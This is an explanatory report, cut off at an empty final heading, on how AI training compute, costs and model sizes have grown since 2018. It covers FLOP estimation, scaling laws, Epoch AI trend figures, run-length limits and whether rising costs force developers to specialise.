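# Growth in AI Training Compute Since 2018 and Whether It Forces Developers to Specialise

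## What training compute, model size and training cost measure

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that for the largest models this number has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2018, and the cost of training has risen with it. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now build models that are meant to be good at nearly everything. If training costs keep multiplying, each company might have to specialise in one field, such as programming or medicine, and leave the others to rivals.

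Whether the trend forces developers to specialise depends partly on what is growing. "Size" and "cost" can each be measured in more than one way, and the results can differ by a factor of twenty or more for the same model.

### Counting the operations

The models at issue are mostly large language models, programs that take in text and predict how it continues. Such a model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and "model size" means how many of them there are. Text enters as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In training, the model predicts the next token, the training program compares the prediction with the real text, and every parameter shifts slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. This happens over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. Almost all of the work is multiplication and addition, and a single addition or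 multiplication of two numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. (FLOP/s, which looks nearly the same, is a speed: the number of operations a chip performs each second.)

A short rule connects the three quantities:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the 6 by counting operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass works out how each parameter contributed to the error and takes about twice as many operations. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that this is because the backward pass needs two calculations at every layer of the network, each taking about as many operations as the forward pass. One finds how the error depends on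 the layer's parameters, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, which is needed to continue the calculation to the previous layer. Two operations forward and four backward make six per parameter per token.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

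*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, puts the model's training compute at 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations, because it uses the unrounded parameter count of 174.6 billion. The estimate leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates the tokens of a passage to one another, because it typically took under 10% of the compute in the models the paper compared. Attention's share of the compute grows with the length of the passage, so the rule somewhat undercounts compute for models trained on very long texts.

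The rule needs a larger change for "mixture-of-experts" models, in which many of the parameters are divided into groups and each token passes through only a few groups. For these models, the formula should use the number of active parameters, meaning those that do arithmetic on a given token. *UberWeb* (2026) gives the example of Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. With 17 trillion training tokens, its compute comes to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the full 400 billion would give an answer about thirty times too high. Trinity Large has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-3 but does less than a tenth of the arithmetic on each token, so total parameter count is now a poor guide to what a model cost to train.

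The arithmetic also depends on the stage of training. In pre-training, the first and traditionally the longest stage, the model learns from a broad body of text, and the factor of 6 applies. Post-training covers the later stages, which shape skills and behaviour. Some of it is fine-tuning on selected examples, where the factor of 6 also applies. Some of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training strengthens whatever produced the better ones. Because the model has to generate this text before learning from it, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts eight operations per parameter for every generated token, two to write it and six to learn from it. A common variant also runs each answer through a frozen reference copy of the model, which adds two more.

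Running a trained model to serve users is called inference. It needs only the forward pass, so it takes about two operations per active parameter per token. By this estimate, inference has used as much compute as pre-training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For GPT-3, that would be 900 billion tokens.

### Estimating compute from the hardware

Developers do not always publish the number of parameters or tokens. An estimator can then start from the machines:

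training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's advertised peak speed that it reaches in practice. It stays well below 100% because processors wait for data from memory or other chips, and because the work never divides perfectly among thousands of them. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database, gives the usual range for large training runs as 30–50%. Its example is ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model that took about 2,500 chip-days to train (the number of chips multiplied by the days they ran) on the V100, an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, the training compute is 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 trillion FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

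Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method usually requires guessing utilisation. Reported utilisation ranges from about 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for LaMDA, a Google language model, so a wrong guess can make the estimate wrong by a factor of two. Chips run faster on less precise numbers, so the estimate can be uncertain by a factor of four if a paper omits which number format its team used. Some authors also count a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, which halves the total.

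If neither method is possible, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is known. These estimates are based on an assumed relationship between compute and scores, so they can't be used to study that relationship, and Epoch AI advises excluding them from such analyses.

The resulting estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI grades each one by its 90% confidence range, which extends a factor of 3 either way for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. Its estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is graded "speculative" because it relies on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the run. If compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 31 is a little over two years of growth. A trend across dozens of models is much more certain than the estimate for any one model, provided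 the errors are not all in the same direction.

### Scaling laws and growth rates

Developers keep multiplying compute because of a pattern called a scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, falls smoothly as a power of compute. The exponent is about 0.05 when developers divide compute well between model size and data, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 11%. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted results from more than 400 models with a formula that includes a floor, because text is partly unpredictable and some loss remains at any scale. Their exponent is larger, between 0.155 and 0.178 according to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), but the two are not directly comparable because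 the teams counted compute differently and fitted different curves. Even with the larger exponent, halving the loss above the floor takes roughly 50 to 90 times the compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the exponent varies between experimental settings, so a scaling law is a fit to observations and could bend outside the tested range. Within that range, a developer who added a fixed amount of compute each year would see smaller and smaller gains.

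Growth in compute is therefore usually quoted as a multiple per year. Some authors give a doubling time instead, or the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. All three describe the same curve. If compute grows by a factor *g* each year, then

doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log *g*

orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀ *g*

Fivefold growth a year is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, because log₁₀ 5 is 0.70. Dividing log₁₀ 2, which is 0.30, by log₁₀ 5 gives a doubling time of 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, shows its growth rates in all three forms.

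| Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 20.5 months | 0.18 | 7.6× |
| 2.5× | 9.1 months | 0.40 | 98× |
| 3.5× | 6.6 months | 0.54 | 525× |
| 4× | 6.0 months | 0.60 | 1,024× |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 3,125× |

Small differences between estimates of the yearly growth rate compound into large differences in total growth. Over eight years, training compute grows by a factor of about 65,000 if it quadruples each year and about 390,000 if it quintuples.

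### Four kinds of spending

The cost of a given amount of compute depends on the chip, its utilisation and its rent. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts FLOP to dollars by dividing the compute by what a chip actually delivers in an hour (peak speed times utilisation) and multiplying by the rent for a chip-hour. Repeating GPT-3's training on the Nvidia H800, which peaks at just under 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, would take about 354,000 chip-hours at 25% utilisation and cost about $700,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Across the ranges that Denain and Wu consider plausible, 15–35% for utilisation and $1.50 to $3.00 for the rent, the cost is between $400,000 and $1.8 million.

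That sum pays for the *final training run*, which produces the model a company releases. Most published estimates of "training cost" refer to this run, and Epoch AI uses "training compute" in the same narrow sense. Both measures leave out everything the developer tried beforehand.

*Research and development compute* includes those attempts: small-scale experiments, failed runs, the generation of artificial training data and unreleased models. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on it in 2024, and that final runs for released models made up only 9.6% of that. They also estimate the share for two much smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their finances to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. It was 12.3% at Z.ai, which spent $216 million in a year, and 22.6% at MiniMax, which spent $141 million. The error bars are wide, particularly for MiniMax, where a single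 video model accounts for about 40% of the estimated cost of final runs. These percentages are shares of spending, and because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, the final runs' share of operations is probably higher.

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) had earlier estimated a much smaller gap. They assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, whereas the shares that Denain and Wu found imply total spending of 4 to 10 times that of the final run. The figures differ partly because Cottier and colleagues estimated the compute behind one model, using evidence from GPT-3 and other models of its generation, while Denain and Wu counted a company's entire research budget, including unsuccessful experiments. The entire budget seems the better measure for judging whether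 a company can afford to stay at the frontier, because a developer there cannot know in advance which experiments it could skip.

*Inference* means running finished models. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference in 2025 and $4.1 billion on research and training. OpenAI divided its compute roughly equally between the two uses that year, after devoting more of it to research in 2024. Inference spending rises and falls with the number of customers, who pay for at least some of it. Research spending comes before a model's first sale and doesn't depend on how many people use the model.

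The last cost is the *purchase of data centres* and the chips inside them. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware on which OpenAI trained GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, while the final run cost $40 million. The second figure is lower because it includes only electricity and the hardware's amortised cost, which is the share of the purchase price for the small part of the chips' working life that the run used. Someone still had to provide the full $800 million before training could begin.

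Planned spending on compute and a company's total compute bill both cover research and serving customers as well as training, so neither can be read as the cost of a model. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also intends to set up its own data centres. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts the company's bill for computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Industry totals are even further from the cost of training. By Epoch AI's estimate, investment in AI computing runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year worldwide, yet OpenAI was using only about 10–15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, for research, training and inference together.

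## How fast training compute has grown since 2018

Published estimates of annual growth in training compute range from about fourfold to more than elevenfold. They differ mostly because the researchers counted different models and covered different years.

### The successive measurements

The first widely read estimate, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as *AI and Compute*, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. OpenAI chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and described their methods in enough detail to allow an estimate. It counted operations where it could and otherwise estimated compute from the hardware, usually assuming 33% utilisation. It aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. Compute rose 300,000-fold between the first system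 in the series, AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained on two graphics cards in less than a week, and the last, AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go.

In February 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI studied a broader sample of "notable" models and found that training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. A model counts as notable if, for example, its paper has more than 1,000 citations, it sets a record on a recognised test, or many people use it. Epoch AI plots the logarithm of each model's compute against its release date and fits a line, whose slope gives the yearly growth. When it repeated the analysis in 2024 with three times as many estimates, it also fitted a separate line to "frontier" models, those that ranked among the ten largest by compute when they came out. Its current figure, from November 2026, is based only on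 the five largest language models at each date.

| Measurement | Models counted | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Selected large results | 2012–2017 | 11.5× | none given |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Notable models | 2010–2022 | 4× | none given here |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
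| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest, without AlphaGo | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest language models | mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Five largest language models | since 2020 | 5× | 4–6× |

The rows for the largest models best show what it takes to stay at the frontier, because the set of notable models includes many cheap academic experiments.

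Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer (the network design behind nearly all of them), and May 2024. Much of this growth was catching up, because language models started far behind the largest training runs, some of which in 2019 still produced systems that played video games. Growth slowed to about fivefold a year once language models reached the scale of those runs, around the time of GPT-3.

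Epoch AI also fitted separate trend lines for three companies and found that training compute grew about fivefold a year at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and about sevenfold at Meta, with wide error ranges. Each company kept increasing the compute used in its own largest training run, so the overall trend doesn't come mainly from rich newcomers displacing older developers.

### Why growth slowed around 2018

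For the ten largest models, Epoch AI compared a single straight line with a line that bends once and a line broken by a sudden jump. It refitted all three to 1,000 random resamples of the data, and both alternatives did better than the single line every time. In the fit with a bend, growth falls to 4.2-fold a year from 2018, although the bend could lie anywhere between October 2016 and August 2019. In the fit with a jump, later growth is 4.8-fold a year. Growth slowed, but neither the date nor the later rate is known precisely.

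Training compute for the largest models grew 6.9-fold a year between 2010 and June 2020, the nearest figure for the years before the break. That period includes two years after the break, so the rate before it was probably a little higher.

Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that early deep learning used far less compute than the available hardware allowed. According to OpenAI, most large results of 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics chips, and those of 2014 to 2016 used ten to a hundred, an increase that a laboratory can make with a single purchase. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, developers needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which take longer to build.

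OpenAI's measurement covered only years when training compute was still easy to increase, which is the main reason the growth rate it found did not last. OpenAI noted that cost would eventually limit how many chips a run could use, at a time when the hardware for the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy.

Ending the trend at AlphaGo Zero made the rate look faster still. AlphaGo Zero used most of its compute to simulate games of Go to learn from, and Epoch AI found that it and a sister system, AlphaGo Master, distorted the whole frontier trend. Including them lowers the growth rate after 2018 to 3.3-fold a year. AlphaGo Zero's training compute is also in doubt. A 300,000-fold increase over AlexNet implies about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, whereas Epoch AI's list of models gives 6.5 × 10²⁰, some 200 times less. The largest run on that list up to AlphaGo Zero's release was GNMT,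 Google's 2016 translation system, at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. With GNMT as the record holder in October 2017, the record had grown 6.6-fold a year since AlexNet, close to Epoch AI's figure for the period. If the lower estimate for AlphaGo Zero is right, the fit without the AlphaGo systems is the better guide to growth after 2018.

If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after GPT-3, the largest run of September 2026 would have used about 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 1,600 times the highest estimate for any model so far.

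### The largest runs from 2018 to 2026

That highest estimate is for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In December 2026, Our World in Data, a publisher of statistical charts that draws on Epoch AI's database, put the model's training compute at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest known run before it was Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025 and which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On these central estimates, GPT-6 Astra used about 1.9 times as much compute as Grok 4.

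| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Likely error, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 (images) | Facebook | May 2018 | 8.7 × 10²¹ | 3× |
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3× |
| BERT-Large | Google | October 2018 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 3× |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 3× |
| T5-11B | Google | October 2019 | 3.3 × 10²² | 3× |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3× |
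| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft, Nvidia | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 3× |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 3× |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 31× |
| Gemini Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 10–31× |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10–31× |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 10–31× |

Epoch AI itself graded the GPT-4 estimate "speculative", so its error range is a factor of 31. The other error ranges are approximate, because they come from applying the definitions in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* to the kind of information behind each estimate. The range is a factor of 3 if the estimate rests on specific technical details from a reliable source, such as the developers' papers for most models up to PaLM. It is a factor of 10 if the estimate rests on information such as a leak or the size of a data centre, and 31 if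 the estimate is little more than an informed guess. Estimates for the older models aren't exact either. Bhatia (2026), in *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia*, gives GPT-2 about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, 2.6 times the figure in the table.

The order of the last two rows is uncertain because the errors are so large. If each estimate had an independent error of a factor of 10, the chance that GPT-6 Astra used more compute than Grok 4 would be a little over 60%.

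The estimate of 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations for GPT-6 Astra is roughly consistent with the number of chips reportedly used. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model as the company's first run on more than 100,000 graphics chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The chips were Nvidia's Blackwell generation, with a peak speed of roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At the usual 30–50% utilisation, 100,000 of them would need about three to five months to perform that many operations, which is a plausible length for a training run.

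The table also shows that the growth rate depends heavily on which model it is measured from. Bhatia calculates that GPT-6 Astra took more than 50 million times the compute of GPT-1, which is 8.6-fold growth a year. But GPT-1 was small even for 2018. ResNeXt-101, an image-recognition model from a month earlier, used almost 500 times as much compute, and growth from ResNeXt-101 to GPT-6 Astra was 4.0-fold a year.

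### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

A training run uses more compute if it has more chips, faster chips, or more time. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor for frontier models since 2018.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th–90th percentile | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |

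The three factors multiply, so Epoch AI calculates their shares from logarithms. The three growth rates multiply to 3.6-fold a year, less than the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measures directly, because different models are missing different figures. For models with all three figures, the product grows 4.3-fold a year, which agrees with the direct measurement.

Utilisation may also have contributed. It rose about 1.1-fold a year among the 22 models with an estimate, but Epoch AI left it out because too few models had one. Among the five largest models at each date, extra chips account for a larger share of the growth, 48%.

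Nearly three-quarters of the growth in training compute came from using more chips and running them for longer. Developers can increase both faster than chip technology improves, as long as they can pay, but they cannot keep lengthening training runs indefinitely.

### The limit on run length

A developer that starts a long run commits itself to the chips and training methods of the starting date. A rival that waits can begin with better ones and may overtake it. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year. A run of *L* years has to start *L* years before that date, so what it achieves is proportional to

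*L* × e^(−*gL*)

The first factor increases with the length of the run, and the second decreases because a longer run has to start with older technology. The product is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year. Then *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 1/1.40 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Because both rates are uncertain, the best length could be between 6 and 14 months.

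The model is simple, and developers can avoid part of the limit it describes by adding new chips during a run. They also have commercial reasons to stop sooner, since they earn nothing from an AI system during a year spent training it.

Training runs for the largest language models have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, slightly less than in the longer series above. At that pace, they would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If the hardware estimate for GPT-6 Astra is right, its run lasted well under nine months, so OpenAI would have some room for a longer one.

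Training compute grows more slowly once training runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* calculated how much compute the largest models could have used if each had trained for exactly one year on its own hardware. This hypothetical compute has grown 3.2-fold a year since 2020 (90% interval 2.3 to 4.3), while actual training compute has grown 4.8-fold a year. Over five years, these rates compound to roughly 340-fold and 2,500-fold growth, respectively.

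Once longer training runs no longer help, any further increase in compute has to come from more or better hardware. Developers could make up for the lost growth by adding chips faster. They have already begun to spread single runs over several data centres, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5.

### Whether the trend still holds

In 2025 the trend seemed to falter. OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more compute for each new generation of GPT, but GPT-5, released that August, probably took less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to OpenAI finding a way to improve its models with less compute.

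Before September 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. That month they began releasing "reasoning models", which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute, so a model that had needed 100 units of pre-training and one of post-training now needed 10 and one.

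OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, training problems and time, and Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at programming. Other developers faced a similar choice. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas thinks a company should test its methods in smaller experiments before committing to a long pre-training run.

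The saving was temporary because reinforcement learning started from such a small base. When post-training takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only 9%. Once the two are equal, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, and concluded in September 2025 that such growth could not last much more than a year. A chart xAI showed at Grok 4's launch suggested that the model's reinforcement learning already used about as much compute as its pre-training.

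Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. The compute estimate for GPT-6 Astra matches that expectation. It is nearly twice the estimate for Grok 4, which Epoch AI had placed slightly above GPT-4.5 in training cost.

In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat smaller rivals. A developer with a better method could therefore stay competitive for a while without matching the compute of the largest run.

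Reinforcement learning also makes the trend harder to measure. Epoch AI left the AlphaGo systems out of its preferred fit partly because they used most of their compute to generate their own training data. Language models now also generate training data when they write answers to learn from. If a large model writes training text for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

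Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to measuring this growth. About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, according to Our World in Data, and many of the gaps are among the newest leading models. The seven largest known training runs all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic may be absent only because nobody has a good estimate for its models. If the largest runs remain secret, the measured trend will be too low.

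The compute used in the largest training run grew about 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, more slowly than fivefold a year. In 2024 Epoch AI tested its growth rates by projecting forward from GPT-3. Fourfold annual growth would have produced a largest run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2023, and fivefold growth 8 × 10²⁵. Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵, fell between the two. The same projection to September 2026 gives 1.9 × 10²⁷ at fourfold growth and 7.9 × 10²⁷ at fivefold. GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute is half the lower figure and about an eighth of the higher one.

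This doesn't refute the fivefold trend. GPT-3 used almost three times as much compute as any earlier language model, so growth measured from it looks slow. Epoch AI instead fits its trend line to the five largest models at each date. Error in the estimate of GPT-6 Astra's compute could also account for the whole gap. But the latest record is weak evidence for fivefold growth, and a rate of around fourfold fits the full period since 2018 better.

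Hardware is the remaining constraint. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for chips. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Emberson had earlier estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock of capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate.

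Training runs can grow faster than the world's supply of chips only by taking a larger share of it, and for now they have room to do so. A cluster of 100,000 Blackwell chips has about the computing power of 250,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, while the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. A training run there could use six times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra's in the same number of months. The computing power of the largest known site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, which is faster than the growth in chip sales.

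Developers' use of compute can grow faster than the world's stock only for a limited time. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their use grew fivefold a year and the world's stock grew 2.5-fold, the three companies would need all of it in about two years. If their use grew 3.2-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI calculated for runs of fixed length, it would take five to six and a half years. A company can also move chips to its final training run from experiments or serving customers, but only until all of them have been moved.

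## How model size has grown, and why it no longer tracks compute

Until about 2020, a model's parameter count was a fair guide to its training compute. From BERT-Large in 2018 to GPT-3 in 2020, size grew about 500-fold and training compute about 1,100-fold. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, does not fit that pattern. According to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), the model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them on each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, a fifth more than PaLM used. PaLM has about half as many parameters in total but uses 17 times as many on each token.

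| Model | Developer | Release | Total parameters | Active per token | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | Google | October 2018 | 340 million | all | published |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | all | published |
| T5-11B | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | all | published |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | all | published |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft, Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | all | published |
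| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | all | published |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | unknown | rumoured |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | about 200 billion | unknown | outside estimate |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | about 400 billion | unknown | outside estimate |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 405 billion | all | published |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | published |
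| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | published |

GPT-4 was the first OpenAI model whose size the company kept secret, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. Since then, most reliable figures have come from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count. Estimates of the trend in size among the leading closed models rely on rumour and inference.

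### The jump after 2018

*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) compiles the parameter counts of 238 notable models from the 1950s to 2022. Model size grew by about 25% a year (0.1 orders of magnitude) until 2018 and roughly eightfold a year (0.9 orders of magnitude) afterwards. Part of the acceleration may reflect a shift towards language models, which have many parameters for the compute they use.

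A single trend line fits the later years poorly because the models fall into two clusters, with almost none in between. Model size grew about threefold a year in the cluster below 20 billion parameters and showed no trend in the cluster above 70 billion. To test whether chance could explain this "parameter gap", Villalobos and colleagues simulated 10,000 histories in which size followed a steady exponential trend with random scatter. They estimated the probability of a gap this wide at about 1 in 100,000. The probability was 2% for language models alone, which made up nearly all of the upper cluster, so the evidence for a gap among them is weaker.

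"Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap" favours two explanations for why few language models have between 20 and 70 billion parameters. First, a single server of 8 or 16 chips could train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters, but anything larger had to be split across servers. That took a lot of engineering and made a slightly larger model poor value, though practitioners contacted for the paper did not mention this as a major factor. Second, GPT-3 was ten times the size of any earlier language model, and researchers who wanted to beat it mostly tried even bigger ones.

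By 2022, the gap had already narrowed from a factor of 10 to a factor of 3.5. Chinchilla, which DeepMind built to test whether the largest models were too big, helped narrow it.

### Two rules for dividing compute

Since training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, a developer with a fixed amount of compute can double the size of a model only by halving its training data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should use 5.4 times the parameters and only 1.9 times the tokens. In their experiments, larger models learned more from each token, so the most efficient use of compute was to train a very large model and stop long before it had finished improving.

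Developers largely followed this rule. GPT-3 and Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, both trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but trained on slightly less text.

Hoffmann and colleagues reached a different answer. Their 400-odd models ranged from 70 million to 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best size for a given budget in three ways:

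- They trained each size of model for several different lengths of time and picked out the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute. Best size grew as compute to the power 0.50.
- They fixed compute at nine levels, varied the size of the model at each, and found the size at which the loss was lowest. The exponent was 0.49.
- They fitted a formula for the loss in terms of size and data to all the runs and solved it for the best size. The exponent was 0.46.

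All three put size and data on a nearly equal footing, with a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each parameter shifts at every step. Training normally lowers this rate gradually, and the small adjustments at the end bring the loss down. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for lowering it in all their runs, so the loss they measured partway through a run was higher than it would have been if the run had been planned to end there. Because this made short runs look worse than they were, the best model for a small budget seemed to be smaller, and to need more data, than it really did, which exaggerated how fast the best model size rises with compute. Many of Kaplan and colleagues' models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, far smaller than the models developers applied the rule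 to.

Chinchilla was the direct test, using the same compute as Gopher but with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, and did worse in only four subjects. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection, it averaged 65.1% against 54.4%. The margins are wide, but this is a single comparison at large scale, and Chinchilla's training text, four times as long as Gopher's, is more likely to include some of the test material. Hoffmann and colleagues are less concerned about this for these two tests than for tests of plain text prediction.

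The growth rate of model size follows from the ratio. If tokens = 20 × parameters, then

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters²

parameters ≈ √(training compute ÷ 120)

For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, this gives 69 billion parameters, almost exactly Chinchilla's size. If compute grows fivefold a year, parameters and training data should each grow by √5, or about 2.2-fold. Under the older rule, parameters would have grown 3.2-fold.

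The new rule also meant that a model trained with GPT-3's compute should have about 51 billion parameters, less than a third of GPT-3's actual size. A developer who switched rules could therefore use about twelve times GPT-3's compute before needing a model larger than GPT-3.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is approximate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, cites later work in which the best ratio depended on data quality and was lower for better text.

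### Total and active parameters

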